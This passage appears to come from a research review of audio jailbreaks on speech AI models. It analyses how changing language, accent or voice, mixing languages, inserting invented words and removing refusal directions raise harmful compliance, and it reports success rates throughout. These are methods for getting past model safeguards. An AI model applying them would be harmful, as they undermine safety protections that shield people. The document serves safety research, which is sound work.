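| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 3% | 32% | 18% |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1% | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0% | 3% | 44% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 1% | 24% | 0% |
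| Average | 7.1% | 22.3% | 45.8% | 50.9% |

Changing language and voice was about twice as effective as changing only the sound, and more effective in nine of the ten models. The difference was clearest in Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen3-Omni, which complied with none of the plain requests and almost none of the English requests with altered sound, but with 44% and 24% respectively when language and voice varied. Both tests used the same number of attempts, so that cannot explain the differences.

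The difference between 22.3% and 45.8% could partly reflect how much the 20 versions varied, regardless of which languages or accents they used. Translating a request and giving it a new speaker changes the input far more than adjusting a recording's pitch.

### Language, accent or speaking style

Of the 2,000 clips with varied language and voice, only 283 are in English, and 100 of those are the plain first attempts. About 90% of the other 1,900 clips are not in English, so the test provides much more evidence about language than about accented English.

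The accent setting is also vague. Feng and colleagues asked text-to-speech software for a "mild non-native" or "strong non-native" accent without naming the speaker's first language. They used Whisper to check that the clips were intelligible, which makes badly distorted speech a less likely explanation for the high success rate. However, that check does not establish whether a voice had the requested accent.

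Feng and colleagues chart the share of successful versions that have each language, accent or other feature, and explain that these shares do not measure each feature's effect. For example, the plain version comes first for every request, which makes English and the neutral accent more common among the successes. At larger numbers of attempts, the successes span many languages, accents and speaking styles. To isolate the effect of accent, researchers would need to give each request the same number of attempts and vary only the accent.

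Emotion and speaking style may contribute too. Feng and colleagues' survey describes one study in which moderately expressed emotion led to more jailbreaks, and another in which changing the speaker's apparent age and gender substantially raised success rates. Hughes and colleagues found that tone of voice had only small effects in the Gemini models, again no more than about five points. None of these results shows how much emotion or style added to the 45.8%.

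### Judge errors and cost

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as jailbreaks, and its errors are independent, a request with 20 harmless replies has an 18% chance of counting as a success. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged reply by hand.

Feng and colleagues used an automatic judge and checked a sample of its labels against human labels (Cohen's kappa 0.858). The same judge scored the sound-only test, where the average was 22.3%. Its errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 45.8%, unless it makes many more mistakes on replies to requests in other languages.

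Preparing and testing 20 versions of a request took about 75 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for one plain attempt. Rewriting the request as an English role-play scenario was faster than testing 20 versions. In tests by Feng and colleagues, a single role-play attempt took about 12 seconds and succeeded 37.6% of the time.

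## What speech recognition errors explain

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with unfamiliar accents, less widely recorded languages and sentences that switch between languages. Models also refuse less often in some of these conditions. Roh and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because the model mishears the dangerous word that would have triggered a refusal but recognises enough of the rest to give a useful answer.

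Mishearing could also lower the jailbreak success rate. A model that mishears the subject of a request answers a different question, and the judge marks the reply as safe or as a deflection.

### Understanding and compliance

The two effects act on different parts of the success rate:

J = U × C

The jailbreak success rate is the chance that the model understands enough of the request to answer it, multiplied by the chance that it complies once it has understood. Mishearing lowers the chance of understanding. If the missed-word hypothesis is right, mishearing also raises the chance of compliance, because the model misses the words that would have prompted it to refuse. The success rate rises only if compliance grows by a larger factor than understanding shrinks. For example, if understanding falls from 95% to 80%, compliance has to rise from 10% to about 11.9% to keep the success rate level.

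A few errors might remove the dangerous word and leave the rest of the request intact, while many errors would make the request unintelligible. The hypothesis therefore predicts that jailbreak success rises and then falls as the word error rate increases.

Word error rate is a crude measure for explaining jailbreak success because it counts every word equally. If a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong and its errors are spread evenly, a ten-word request has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but any particular word has only a 5% chance of being wrong. Recognisers usually do worse on rare words, and many dangerous words are rare.

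### Error rates by accent, language and mixture

The best-known evidence on accent comes from *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020), which tested five commercial recognisers on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was equally large when both groups said the same phrases, so pronunciation affects error rates.

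Roh and colleagues measured transcription errors by accent with a 2023 version of Whisper, but only on clips with altered sound. With added echo, Whisper's word error rate was 9.3% for American English, between 9.5% and 11.8% for five of the six regional accent voices, and 25.9% for the sixth, the Kenyan voice. The higher Kenyan rate could reflect a poor synthetic voice rather than the accent.

For languages, *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark of 14 audio language models and three cascades, provides word error rates on audiobook recordings:

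| System | English | Spanish | French | Portuguese | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 4.9% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 8.9% |
| Whisper-1 | 5.3% | 7.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 7.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 11.3% | 9.9% | 14.2% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.3% | 20.5% | 29.3% | 26.9% | 34.3% | 24.0% |

Error rates mostly differ little between languages for GPT-4o Transcribe and Whisper-1, which are dedicated speech recognisers. They differ more for the two Qwen models, which reply to speech directly. Some of the Qwen errors are due to formatting, because Qwen2-Audio often adds an introduction before the transcript and every extra word counts as a mistake.

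The gaps are larger in languages with less recorded speech. On a different set of recordings, GPT-4o Transcribe had a word error rate of 4.0% in English, 20.7% in Hebrew and 25.5% in Bengali. Qwen2.5-Omni had 5.7% in English and more than 130% in both Hebrew and Bengali.

Recognisers make more errors when speakers mix languages. Mazumder and Anil cite a relative increase of 30% to 50%, which would raise a 5% error rate to between 6.5% and 7.5%. They also describe a version of Whisper adapted to mixed speech that still had an error rate of 14.2%.

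Much of the clustering comes from training data. Developers have plenty of recordings in each major language but few that mix languages, and a recogniser trained only on single-language recordings has had no examples of a switch within an utterance. It also has to identify the language being spoken. If it gets this wrong at a switch, it may try to match Italian sounds to a German word. Identifying the language is harder when the speaker carries the accent of one language into the other, as the synthetic voice in SpeechJBB does.

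Roh and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio on clean speech, so their results can be roughly compared with the model's word error rates in the table. Jailbreak success rates were higher in Portuguese, German and Italian (8.9% to 9.7%) than in Spanish (7.4%) and French (4.2%), and so were word error rates. English breaks this pattern, because the model transcribed it slightly less accurately than Spanish but complied with only 1.9% of harmful requests in English. Recognition errors might therefore explain some of the differences among the other languages, but they do not explain why jailbreaks succeeded less often in English than in Spanish.

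### Altered sound as a test

Echo and reverberation make speech harder to recognise by different amounts, so comparing them can show whether jailbreak success rises and then falls as recognition errors increase. The table gives averages over the six languages that Roh and colleagues tested. It leaves out the whisper effect because most of the published success rates for that effect are unreliable.

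| Sound | Word error rate | Rise in jailbreak success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | 10.8% | 11.7 |
| Guitar | 25.8% | 27.4 |
| Room | 64.6% | 23.3 |
| Railway | 71.2% | 22.2 |

The guitar setting raised jailbreak success most, although Whisper made far fewer errors on it than on the room and railway clips. Roh and colleagues conclude that success is higher when transcription errors are larger, but the table better fits a pattern in which success rises and then falls as errors increase. Their discussion also gives averages that conflict with their results, such as 158.1% for the railway setting instead of 71.2%.

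Across the four settings, the jailbreak success rate for American English keeps rising with the word error rate, up to 28.4% in the railway setting, where Whisper got 47.6% of words wrong. The settings also differ in many ways besides their error rates, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself.

The regional accent voices are a better test because the type of distortion stays fixed while the error rate varies. The success rates here are recalculated from each model's results.

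| Voice | Echo: word errors | Echo: success | Railway: word errors | Railway: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 9.5% | 5.9% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
| Singapore | 10.2% | 9.8% | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Australia | 10.2% | 9.1% | 57.6% | 30.9% |
| Nigeria | 10.8% | 10.2% | 90.9% | 28.6% |
| South Africa | 11.8% | 14.3% | 97.3% | 26.7% |
| Kenya | 25.9% | 11.8% | 104.5% | 24.4% |

With echo, voices that Whisper transcribed less accurately generally had higher success rates (rank correlation 0.93), but in the railway setting, where errors were much more common, they generally had lower success rates (−0.94). The missed-word hypothesis predicts this reversal, although six synthetic voices are a small sample. In the room setting, error rates ranged from 50% to 101%, but success rates stayed between 31% and 34%, with no clear trend.

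In the railway setting, success fell as transcription errors increased in some models but rose in others. From the three voices with the fewest errors to the three with the most, average success dropped from 42% to 23% in MiniCPM-o and from 28% to 10% in Ultravox, but rose from 15% to 24% in Qwen2-Audio and from 40% to 48% in MERaLiON. Ultravox behaved much like a cascade in Billa's comparison, which may explain why it gives harmful help less often when transcription fails. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its matching cascade, so Whisper's errors may be a poor guide to how well it recognizes speech.

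Word errors alone do not easily explain the Spanish results. With echo, Whisper got 5.3% of Spanish words wrong, a lower rate than in English. Yet the jailbreak success rate against Qwen2-Audio rose from 7.4% to 24.3% in Spanish and only from 1.9% to 2.7% in English. Some echo results for Spanish repeat figures from other rows, but the 24.3% figure does not.

The result for the Kenyan voice with the whisper effect is weak evidence about either effect of mishearing, although it looks like an even stronger counterexample. The word error rate was 346%, but average success rose only from 2.4% to 3.3%. A minority of clips may account for the high error rate, because recognisers sometimes repeat a phrase many times. If Whisper produced 240 words for a 12-word request, that clip's error rate would be 2,000%. If the other clips had an error rate of 12%, about one such clip in six would bring the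 average to 346%. The models could then have understood most of the requests and refused them as usual. Checking this would require error rates for individual clips.

Roh and colleagues published no word error rates for clean clips or for foreign-language voices reading English, so the missed-word hypothesis remains untested for those voices.

### Harmless requests in mixed speech

In a control test by Ceccatelli and colleagues, models answered 70.9% of harmless requests in single languages, 67.6% in English-mixed pairs and 55.7% in non-English pairs. Deflections rose across the same three groups, from 4.6% to 7.4% to 16.7%. Needless refusals rose only from 24.6% in single languages to 27.3% in non-English pairs, so deflections account for most of the drop in answers.

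If worse comprehension were the only change, fewer harmful requests would have succeeded in non-English pairs. Instead, the jailbreak success rate rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. The decomposition shows how much compliance must have changed. Leaving out deflections, the share of replies that complied was

single languages: 16.39 / (16.39 + 81.54) = 16.7%

non-English pairs: 20.92 / (20.92 + 69.76) = 23.1%

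The refusal rates are 81.54% and 69.76%. If compliance had stayed at 16.7%, the extra deflections would have lowered the success rate to about 15.2%. Estimating comprehension from harmless requests gives a similar result, with compliance among understood requests rising from about 17% to 25%. As with the raw success rates, part of this rise comes from leaving out English.

The correction matters most for Voxtral. Its success rate hardly changed, but among replies that either refused or complied, the share that complied rose from 47.7% to 56.9%. Voxtral also deflected 17.8% of harmless requests in non-English pairs, compared with 2.0% in single languages. It therefore understood fewer requests but was less likely to refuse the harmful ones it understood, and these effects roughly offset each other in its success rate.

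Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding cannot explain the rise in jailbreaks. Their control rules out a general loss of comprehension, but it can't rule out the missed-word hypothesis, because a harmless request has no dangerous word for the model to miss. A model could answer harmless mixed requests well and still mishear the dangerous word in a harmful request.

Differences between the nine models do not rule out that possibility. Increases in deflections of harmless requests were almost uncorrelated with increases in jailbreak success (rank correlation −0.02), but models with larger increases in deflections tended to have larger increases in compliance once deflections are left out (0.77). Mishearing may have weakened refusal in these models while also making more of their replies irrelevant, with the two effects roughly cancelling out in the jailbreak success rate. The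 0.77 correlation could also arise if some models are generally weak on mixed speech, and so are worse both at understanding it and at recognising harm in it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case where poor comprehension seems to explain little of the rise in jailbreak success. It answered 76.6% of harmless requests in single languages and 74.4% in non-English pairs, yet its jailbreak success rate almost tripled. Speech recognition errors also can't explain why several models refuse less often when given mixed-language text.

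### Invented words near the harmful ones

Ceccatelli and colleagues came closer to testing the missed-word hypothesis by inserting nonsense words near the harmful words, in three increasing amounts. They kept every original word, and reviewers checked that people could still work out the request.

| Amount inserted | Refused | Deflected | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 5.4% | 18.4% |
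| Low | 72.1% | 7.6% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 65.6% | 11.9% | 22.5% |
| High | 63.4% | 11.9% | 24.6% |

Successful jailbreaks and deflections both increased, which would be expected if some requests lost the cue that marked them as harmful and others lost their meaning. SALMONN was again the exception, and its jailbreak success rate fell from 17.7% to 9.1%.

The researchers also asked the models about the invented words. At the low amount, models replaced them with real words in 56.7% of cases on average and rarely gave them a harmful meaning. GPT-4o replaced 96.8% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 68.1% as invented. The success rate still nearly doubled in both models at the high amount, from 11.1% to 21.1% in GPT-4o and from 4.8% to 8.5% in Gemini, so noticing the invented words seems to have given little protection.

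Ceccatelli and colleagues infer that models stop recognising the harmful words but keep enough context to comply. This is close to the missed-word hypothesis, although they conclude that misunderstanding does not explain the effect of mixed speech. But they asked only about the invented words, not the harmful ones, so the models may have recognised the harmful words and still failed to refuse because the sentence was unusual.

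### Transcription, topics and arithmetic

The same nine models also took three general comprehension tests in single-language speech: transcribing recordings, sorting spoken statements into seven topics and solving spoken arithmetic problems. The transcription score measures how much the model's words overlap with the correct ones, so higher is better. The last column is the jailbreak success rate across all single-language and mixed clips.

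| Model | Transcription | Topics | Arithmetic | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 76.6% | 97.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 3n | 94.0% | 66.5% | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 96.8% | 63.6% | 74.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 66.3% | 91.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 95.6% | 71.3% | 43.0% | 12.1% |
| SALMONN | 3.8% | 54.1% | 2.2% | 17.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 80.3% | 65.3% | 6.3% | 25.4% |
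| Gemma 4 | 95.3% | 68.3% | 14.8% | 29.2% |
| Voxtral | 63.2% | 73.0% | 72.9% | 48.3% |

Ceccatelli and colleagues cite Voxtral and Gemma 4 as evidence that good comprehension does not make a model safe. Voxtral had the second-best topic comprehension but the highest jailbreak success rate. Gemma 4 transcribed speech about as well as Qwen2.5-Omni but complied with more than twice as many harmful requests.

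A low score on a speech task may not mean that the model misheard. Voxtral's transcription score was 94.6% in English, about 60% in Spanish and French, 52.0% in Italian and 48.9% in German. But it sorted statements by topic as accurately in German (73.7%) as in English (72.9%), so it may understand German speech but fail to write it down as asked, for example by translating some of it into English. Gemma 3n transcribed well but gave no answer to 91.0% of the arithmetic problems, so its arithmetic score of 2.1% probably has little to do with mishearing.

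Across the nine models, better transcription goes with lower jailbreak success (rank correlation −0.63), while topic scores show almost no relationship (−0.03) and arithmetic scores show a weak one (−0.28). With so few models, none of these correlations is statistically significant. The models also differ in their safety training, which could easily outweigh any effect of speech recognition. A stronger test would use clips of the same request and compare one model's jailbreak rate when it recognized the dangerous word with its rate when it did not.

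### Replies that are safe by accident

In the tests by Savoldi and colleagues, 9.9% of GPT-realtime-2's replies were safe by accident, the largest share of any model tested. The share was 4.8% for Phi-4-Multimodal, 3.5% for Qwen2-Audio, 2.8% for Gemma 4 and at most 1.3% for the other four models.

Excluding GPT-realtime-2's replies to requests it misunderstood raises its unsafe share only from 1.1% to 1.2%. This assumes that the model would have treated those requests like the others if it had understood them. If it had complied with all of them, the unsafe share would have been 11.0%. With perfect understanding, the share should lie between 1.2% and 11.0%, provided the misunderstood requests were at least as likely as the rest to get an unsafe reply.

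Some of the 9.9% of replies that were safe by accident cannot come from misheard speech. The figure appears to cover the whole test set, including the roughly three quarters of requests whose harmful words were typed. The share of spoken requests that got an accidentally safe reply would be about 40% if all such replies came from spoken requests, or about 10% if they were spread evenly across the test set. GPT-realtime-2 gave more of these replies to non-native English speakers, so mishearing probably accounts for at least part of the total.

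Voxtral had the highest share of unsafe replies, but only 0.8% of its replies were safe by accident. It evidently understood nearly all the requests well enough to give relevant replies, so a general failure to understand them cannot explain its harmful answers.

### Cascades and direct-audio models

If the separate transcription step had a large effect on refusal, a cascade and a direct-audio model from the same family should refuse at different rates. *AHELM* used spoken attacks from the 2024 VoiceJailbreak study to compare three cascades, each pairing a dedicated speech recogniser with GPT-4o, with OpenAI's audio versions of GPT-4o. The table also gives word error rates on a separate set of noisy recordings.

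| System | Attacks refused | Word error rate in noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio, December 2024 | 99.4% | 45.1% |
| Whisper-1 with GPT-4o | 98.9% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe with GPT-4o | 98.9% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe with GPT-4o | 97.8% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o Audio, October 2024 | 97.8% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 51.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 46.7% | 39.9% |

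The refusal rates are consistent with a set of 180 attacks, so the five systems built on GPT-4o differ by at most three replies. Transcribing the speech first made almost no difference. *AHELM* notes that OpenAI may have trained its models against these particular attacks after the 2024 study. Refusal rates this close to 100% also leave little room for a difference to appear. The comparison did not vary accent or language, so cascades and direct-audio models could still differ on the speech that recognisers handle worst.

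Accurate recognition did not guarantee refusal either. A May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro made the fewest recognition errors in noise of all 17 systems but refused only about half of the attacks.

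## What safety training explains

Understanding a harmful request and refusing it are separate skills, and developers train them with different data. A model can fully understand a harmful request in spoken Italian and still help with it, because most of the refusals it learned from were replies to typed English.

### How models learn to refuse

A language model that has only learned to predict text has no particular reason to turn a harmful request down. Developers usually add refusal in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example requests with suitable replies, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust it until it writes similar replies. In preference training, people or another model compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each reply a score r that fits those choices:

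P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a refusal scores 2 points higher than a harmful answer, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer the refusal 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring replies. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, trains the language model on the pairs of replies that raters compared, without a separate reward model.

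Developers train their models differently. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 went through both steps, Qwen2.5 had two stages of reinforcement learning, and Gemma 2 was also trained on another model's outputs and made by combining several trained versions.

In safety training, the model learns to refuse from examples rather than from a definition of harm, so it has to generalise to requests that look different. The typical example is English text. To refuse a harmful request in spoken Italian, the model has to carry refusal over from English to Italian and from text to speech, and either transfer can fail independently.

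### From English to other languages

The best-known evidence on language is a 2023 study by Yong and colleagues. GPT-4 gave harmful help with 79% of the requests they translated into languages with little training data, compared with less than 15% for languages with plenty of data. A request counted toward the 79% if any of several translations worked.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a small retest on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. Gaikwad machine-translated 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection, into five languages and used a small version of Llama Guard 3 to label the replies. He then dropped the 25 requests for copyrighted text because they measured capability instead of safety. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so a low rate of unsafe replies in Yoruba would not have measured refusal.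 The table shows the number of unsafe replies to the other 75 requests. Contextual requests come with background material.

| Language | Standard requests (50) | Contextual requests (25) | Unsafe share of all 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 6.7% |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 9.3% |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 9.3% |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 10.7% |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 10.7% |

The 375 prompts in the five other languages drew 35 unsafe replies. Gaikwad's significance test (p = 0.0013) treats those prompts as independent, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages. The result also holds for single languages. Eight requests drew an unsafe reply in Bengali but not in English, and none did the reverse. If language made no difference, the chance of all eight differing in that direction would be 1 in 256.

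Gaikwad credits two more years of multilingual safety training for the fall from 79% to 9.3%. However, the improvement may be much smaller than that, because the two figures come from different models and use different definitions of success. If a request counted as successful whenever any of the five translations worked, Llama's rate would be between 10.7% and 46.7%, depending on how much the successful requests overlap between languages.

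In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the same Llama model and two others on 572 typed requests in each of 14 languages. They translated the replies back into English and used an automatic judge to decide whether the model had complied. The table shows results for seven of the languages.

| Model | English | Spanish | Italian | French | German | Korean | Yoruba |
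|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 12.4% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Refusal carries over from English with little loss to the four European languages that appear in most of the speech tests, but it largely fails in Yoruba. The amount of training text does not fully explain this pattern, since Korean has far more of it than Yoruba and Llama still complied with 29.2% of Korean requests.

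For Llama in Yoruba, Gaikwad found 9.3% unsafe replies, and Wang and colleagues found 82.9% compliance. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) report 100% in *Minionese*, where they count every coherent reply that is not a refusal. The three studies used different requests and judges, and they also counted different things. A model that does not refuse in Yoruba may still fail to write anything useful. The literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites work by Shen and colleagues in which models were both less safe and worse at following instructions in languages with less data. Gaikwad's 9.3% is also uncertain because no Yoruba speaker checked the labels, and a small classifier could easily miss harmful content in Yoruba.

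The review attributes weak transfer mainly to uneven language coverage in the original training text and a shortage of preference data written by native speakers. Both explanations are plausible, but comparing finished models cannot separate them. Separating them would require training the same model several times, varying the language coverage and the amount of native-speaker preference data.

### One refusal direction for many languages

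Researchers have also looked for the cause inside models. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, which works like a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Wang and colleagues averaged the positions for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and took the difference:

refusal direction = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The further a request lies along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse it. Removing the English direction from the model's calculations increased compliance with harmful requests in every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, and compliance approached or exceeded 90% in languages where the model normally refuses. Adding the English direction reduced compliance. In Gemma, compliance fell to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

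These models therefore seem to use much the same refusal mechanism in every language they handle safely. Wang and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks outside English succeed because the models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages. They measured this separation with a silhouette score, where 1 means two tight, distant groups and 0 means overlapping ones. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German.

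Those scores do not predict refusal well. Yoruba has a higher score than German, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of Yoruba requests and 3.5% of German ones. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group in the wrong place, which raises the score. A more direct test supports their account. They computed the average difference between the model's representations of harmful requests it complied with and those it refused. Adding that difference to the representations of refused requests made the model comply with 20% to 70% of them, and subtracting it from those of successful requests made the model refuse nearly all of them. Small shifts in how a model represents a request can therefore change whether it refuses.

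Ifebi and colleagues studied three models in 18 languages to try to locate the failure more precisely. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using only the models' internal activations. In most languages, the classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell to near chance in the later layers. Ifebi and colleagues infer that in the languages with the least data, the models stop representing the harm at all. In languages such as Swahili, the models do represent it, but too weakly along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. Qwen2.5 failed to refuse 96% of the Swahili requests.

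The evidence that models recognize harmful requests without refusing them is weaker than it looks. The researchers made each harmless request by taking a harmful one and replacing the harmful phrase, so a classifier could succeed by detecting particular words instead of harm. The relationship between the models' internal signals for harm and refusal also varied by model. In Llama and Aya, languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal (r = −0.68 and −0.79), while in Qwen2.5 the two tended to rise together (r = 0.53).

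Ifebi and colleagues' test of mixed text is closer to the speech experiments on code-switching. They translated only the words that made each request harmful and left the rest in English. When those words were in Yoruba, Llama failed to refuse 82% of the requests. They suggest that mixing disrupts how the model identifies the language, but they did not test that explanation, because they measured harm and refusal signals on fully translated requests. Llama may simply not have known the Yoruba words.

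### Safety features tied to language

In August 2026, Upadhyaya and Sikdar published a more detailed analysis of the three models in the compliance table. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal numbers into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each layer and each of eight languages, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful reply, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language. They measured how similar the features' directions were, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

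In Llama and Qwen2.5, features that predicted harm overlapped most with language features in the late layers, where the safety signals were also strongest. The average similarity in those layers was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen2.5, compared with about 0.1 in Gemma.

The researchers tested whether the overlap mattered by changing the features while the models were writing. In one experiment with Vietnamese requests, they switched off the features linked to harmless Vietnamese replies and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. Harmful replies fell by 1.9 to 6.3 percentage points, but the side effects varied much more.

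| Model | Similarity of Vietnamese and Chinese features | Fall in share of lines in Vietnamese | Highly fluent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.4 points | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | 5.1 points | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 61.3 points | 64% |

In Qwen2.5, a change aimed at safety made the model largely stop writing Vietnamese. In another experiment, switching off harm features for Hindi reduced harmful replies in all three models, but Llama and Qwen2.5 also wrote much less Hindi, while Gemma kept to the language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar report that fluency followed the degree of overlap here too. That holds when Gemma is compared with the other two, but Llama was slightly less fluent than Qwen2.5 despite having slightly less overlap.

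An experiment with German shows that the side effects can be limited. At a layer of Llama where safety and language features barely overlapped, strengthening the features linked to harmless replies cut the rate of harmful replies by 12.1 points, while the share of lines in German fell by only 5.7 points.

English safety features were the most isolated. In the late layers, their similarity to those of any other language was at most 0.09 in Llama, 0.10 in Gemma and 0.25 in Qwen2.5, while Arabic and Russian harm features in Qwen2.5 reached 0.68. This seems to conflict with the finding that an English refusal direction works in other languages. The choice of models cannot explain this, because both studies used the same three.

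The two studies measured different things, however. The refusal direction is a single average over all the differences between harmful and harmless requests. The feature analysis compares only five features out of thousands, chosen because they predict how the model replied to potentially harmful questions. Different features in different languages could all push the model along the same refusal direction. A model would then have one refusal mechanism across languages but rely on partly language-specific signals to activate it. This would explain why removing the mechanism works across languages but activating it works less well in some. Neither study tested this explanation. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also say they cannot tell whether training data, safety training or model design causes the overlap.

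### From text to speech

Typed requests show how much of the language gap exists without speech. In the 2025 language comparison by Roh and colleagues, the average gap between English and the other five languages was 1.8 percentage points for typed requests and 5.1 for spoken ones. Weaker refusal outside English can account for about a third of the spoken gap, or half if the unusual German result is excluded. The rest must come from recognition errors, incomplete transfer of refusal to speech, or both.

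How well safety training transfers to speech varies by model. Peng and colleagues tested 12 models and found that plain harmful requests succeeded 21.5% of the time as audio and 17.0% as text. LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 were more vulnerable to audio, while SpeechGPT and Spirit LM were more vulnerable to text. They attribute higher success rates with audio to too little safety training for speech, and lower ones to poor comprehension of speech. Aloufi and colleagues found a similar split on a small scale, with Phi-4 giving slightly more toxic replies to audio and Qwen2-Audio to text.

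Two findings by Foo and Lee suggest that spoken requests engage the refusal mechanism that models learned from text. First, refusal in direct-audio models depends mainly on the layers of the original text model. Second, when Qwen2.5-Omni processed spoken requests, removing a refusal direction computed from typed requests had 99% of the effect of removing one computed from speech. When it processed typed requests, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. Foo and Lee measured these effects on the model's tendency to begin its reply with a refusal.

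That lean does not always determine the reply. Removing the direction turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni and 49% in Voxtral, but only 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5-Audio. The size of the main effect also depends on which harmless requests are used for comparison. The original ones came from templates and the harmful requests did not, so part of the direction reflected phrasing. With more natural harmless requests, the effect shrank by three quarters. Qwen2.5-Omni also refused every harmful request before the intervention, so the experiment explains how it refuses clear synthetic speech but not why it answers harmful requests in other speech.

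Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, tested whether three models still refused harmful spoken requests after further training on harmless spoken questions. The jailbreak success rate rose most in Kimi-Audio, from 4.6% to 87.1%, when the training questions were those closest in meaning to harmful requests. Randomly chosen questions had smaller effects but still raised the rate on AdvBench in eight of nine runs.

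The training was repeated for two of the models with the same questions in text form. The table shows jailbreak success rates on spoken AdvBench requests.

| Model | Before | After training on speech | After training on the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

Training Audio Flamingo 3 on harmless speech weakened refusal, while training it on the same words as text strengthened refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both kinds of training weakened refusal, and text weakened it more. The researchers attribute the difference to how each model passes speech to its language model. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the speech vectors into a region far from text, while Qwen2.5-Omni keeps them closer to text.

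They also argue that the retrained models still detect harm but no longer act on it. Their evidence is that training left the speech encoder unchanged but weakened the refusal signal in the late layers. The unchanged encoder means that the language model received the same input as before, but it doesn't show that the model still detected the harm. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they computed the refusal signal by comparing 519 refused requests with a single successful one, so the signal may largely reflect the peculiarities of that one request.

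Studies comparing how audio models represent harmful and harmless requests have conflicting results. *SARSteer* (2025) reports that in Qwen2-Audio the two kinds overlap in the early layers when given as text but separate clearly in every layer when given as audio. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) shows them mixed together in the older Qwen-Audio, using inputs that combined audio and text. The papers used different models and requests, and both relied on t-SNE, which draws two-dimensional maps that can distort distances. Even clear separation would not guarantee refusal. Foo and Lee could tell harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at an early layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, but removing the difference there had about one seventieth of the effect of removing it at a middle layer.

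None of these studies compares how a model represents the same harmful request in different accents or spoken languages. Roh and colleagues included accented speech in some of their training data, but they generated all their harmful requests with a single text-to-speech service. The idea that an unfamiliar accent weakens refusal even when the model recognizes every word is therefore plausible but untested. The strongest hint comes from Savoldi and colleagues, who found that models gave more harmful replies to typed requests when a silent audio clip was attached, which shows that audio can weaken refusal even when no words are misrecognized.

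### Invented words and the recognition of dangerous terms

When Ceccatelli and colleagues placed invented words near the harmful terms, the average jailbreak success rate rose from 18.37% to 24.6% at the highest density of invented words. Models gave these words a harmful meaning in only 11% of cases on average at the lowest density, and dismissed 72.2% of them as noise at the highest. The invented words therefore seem to work by changing how the models process the original request.

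The increase was smaller for speech that already mixed two non-English languages:

| Speech | No invented words | Highest density | Increase |
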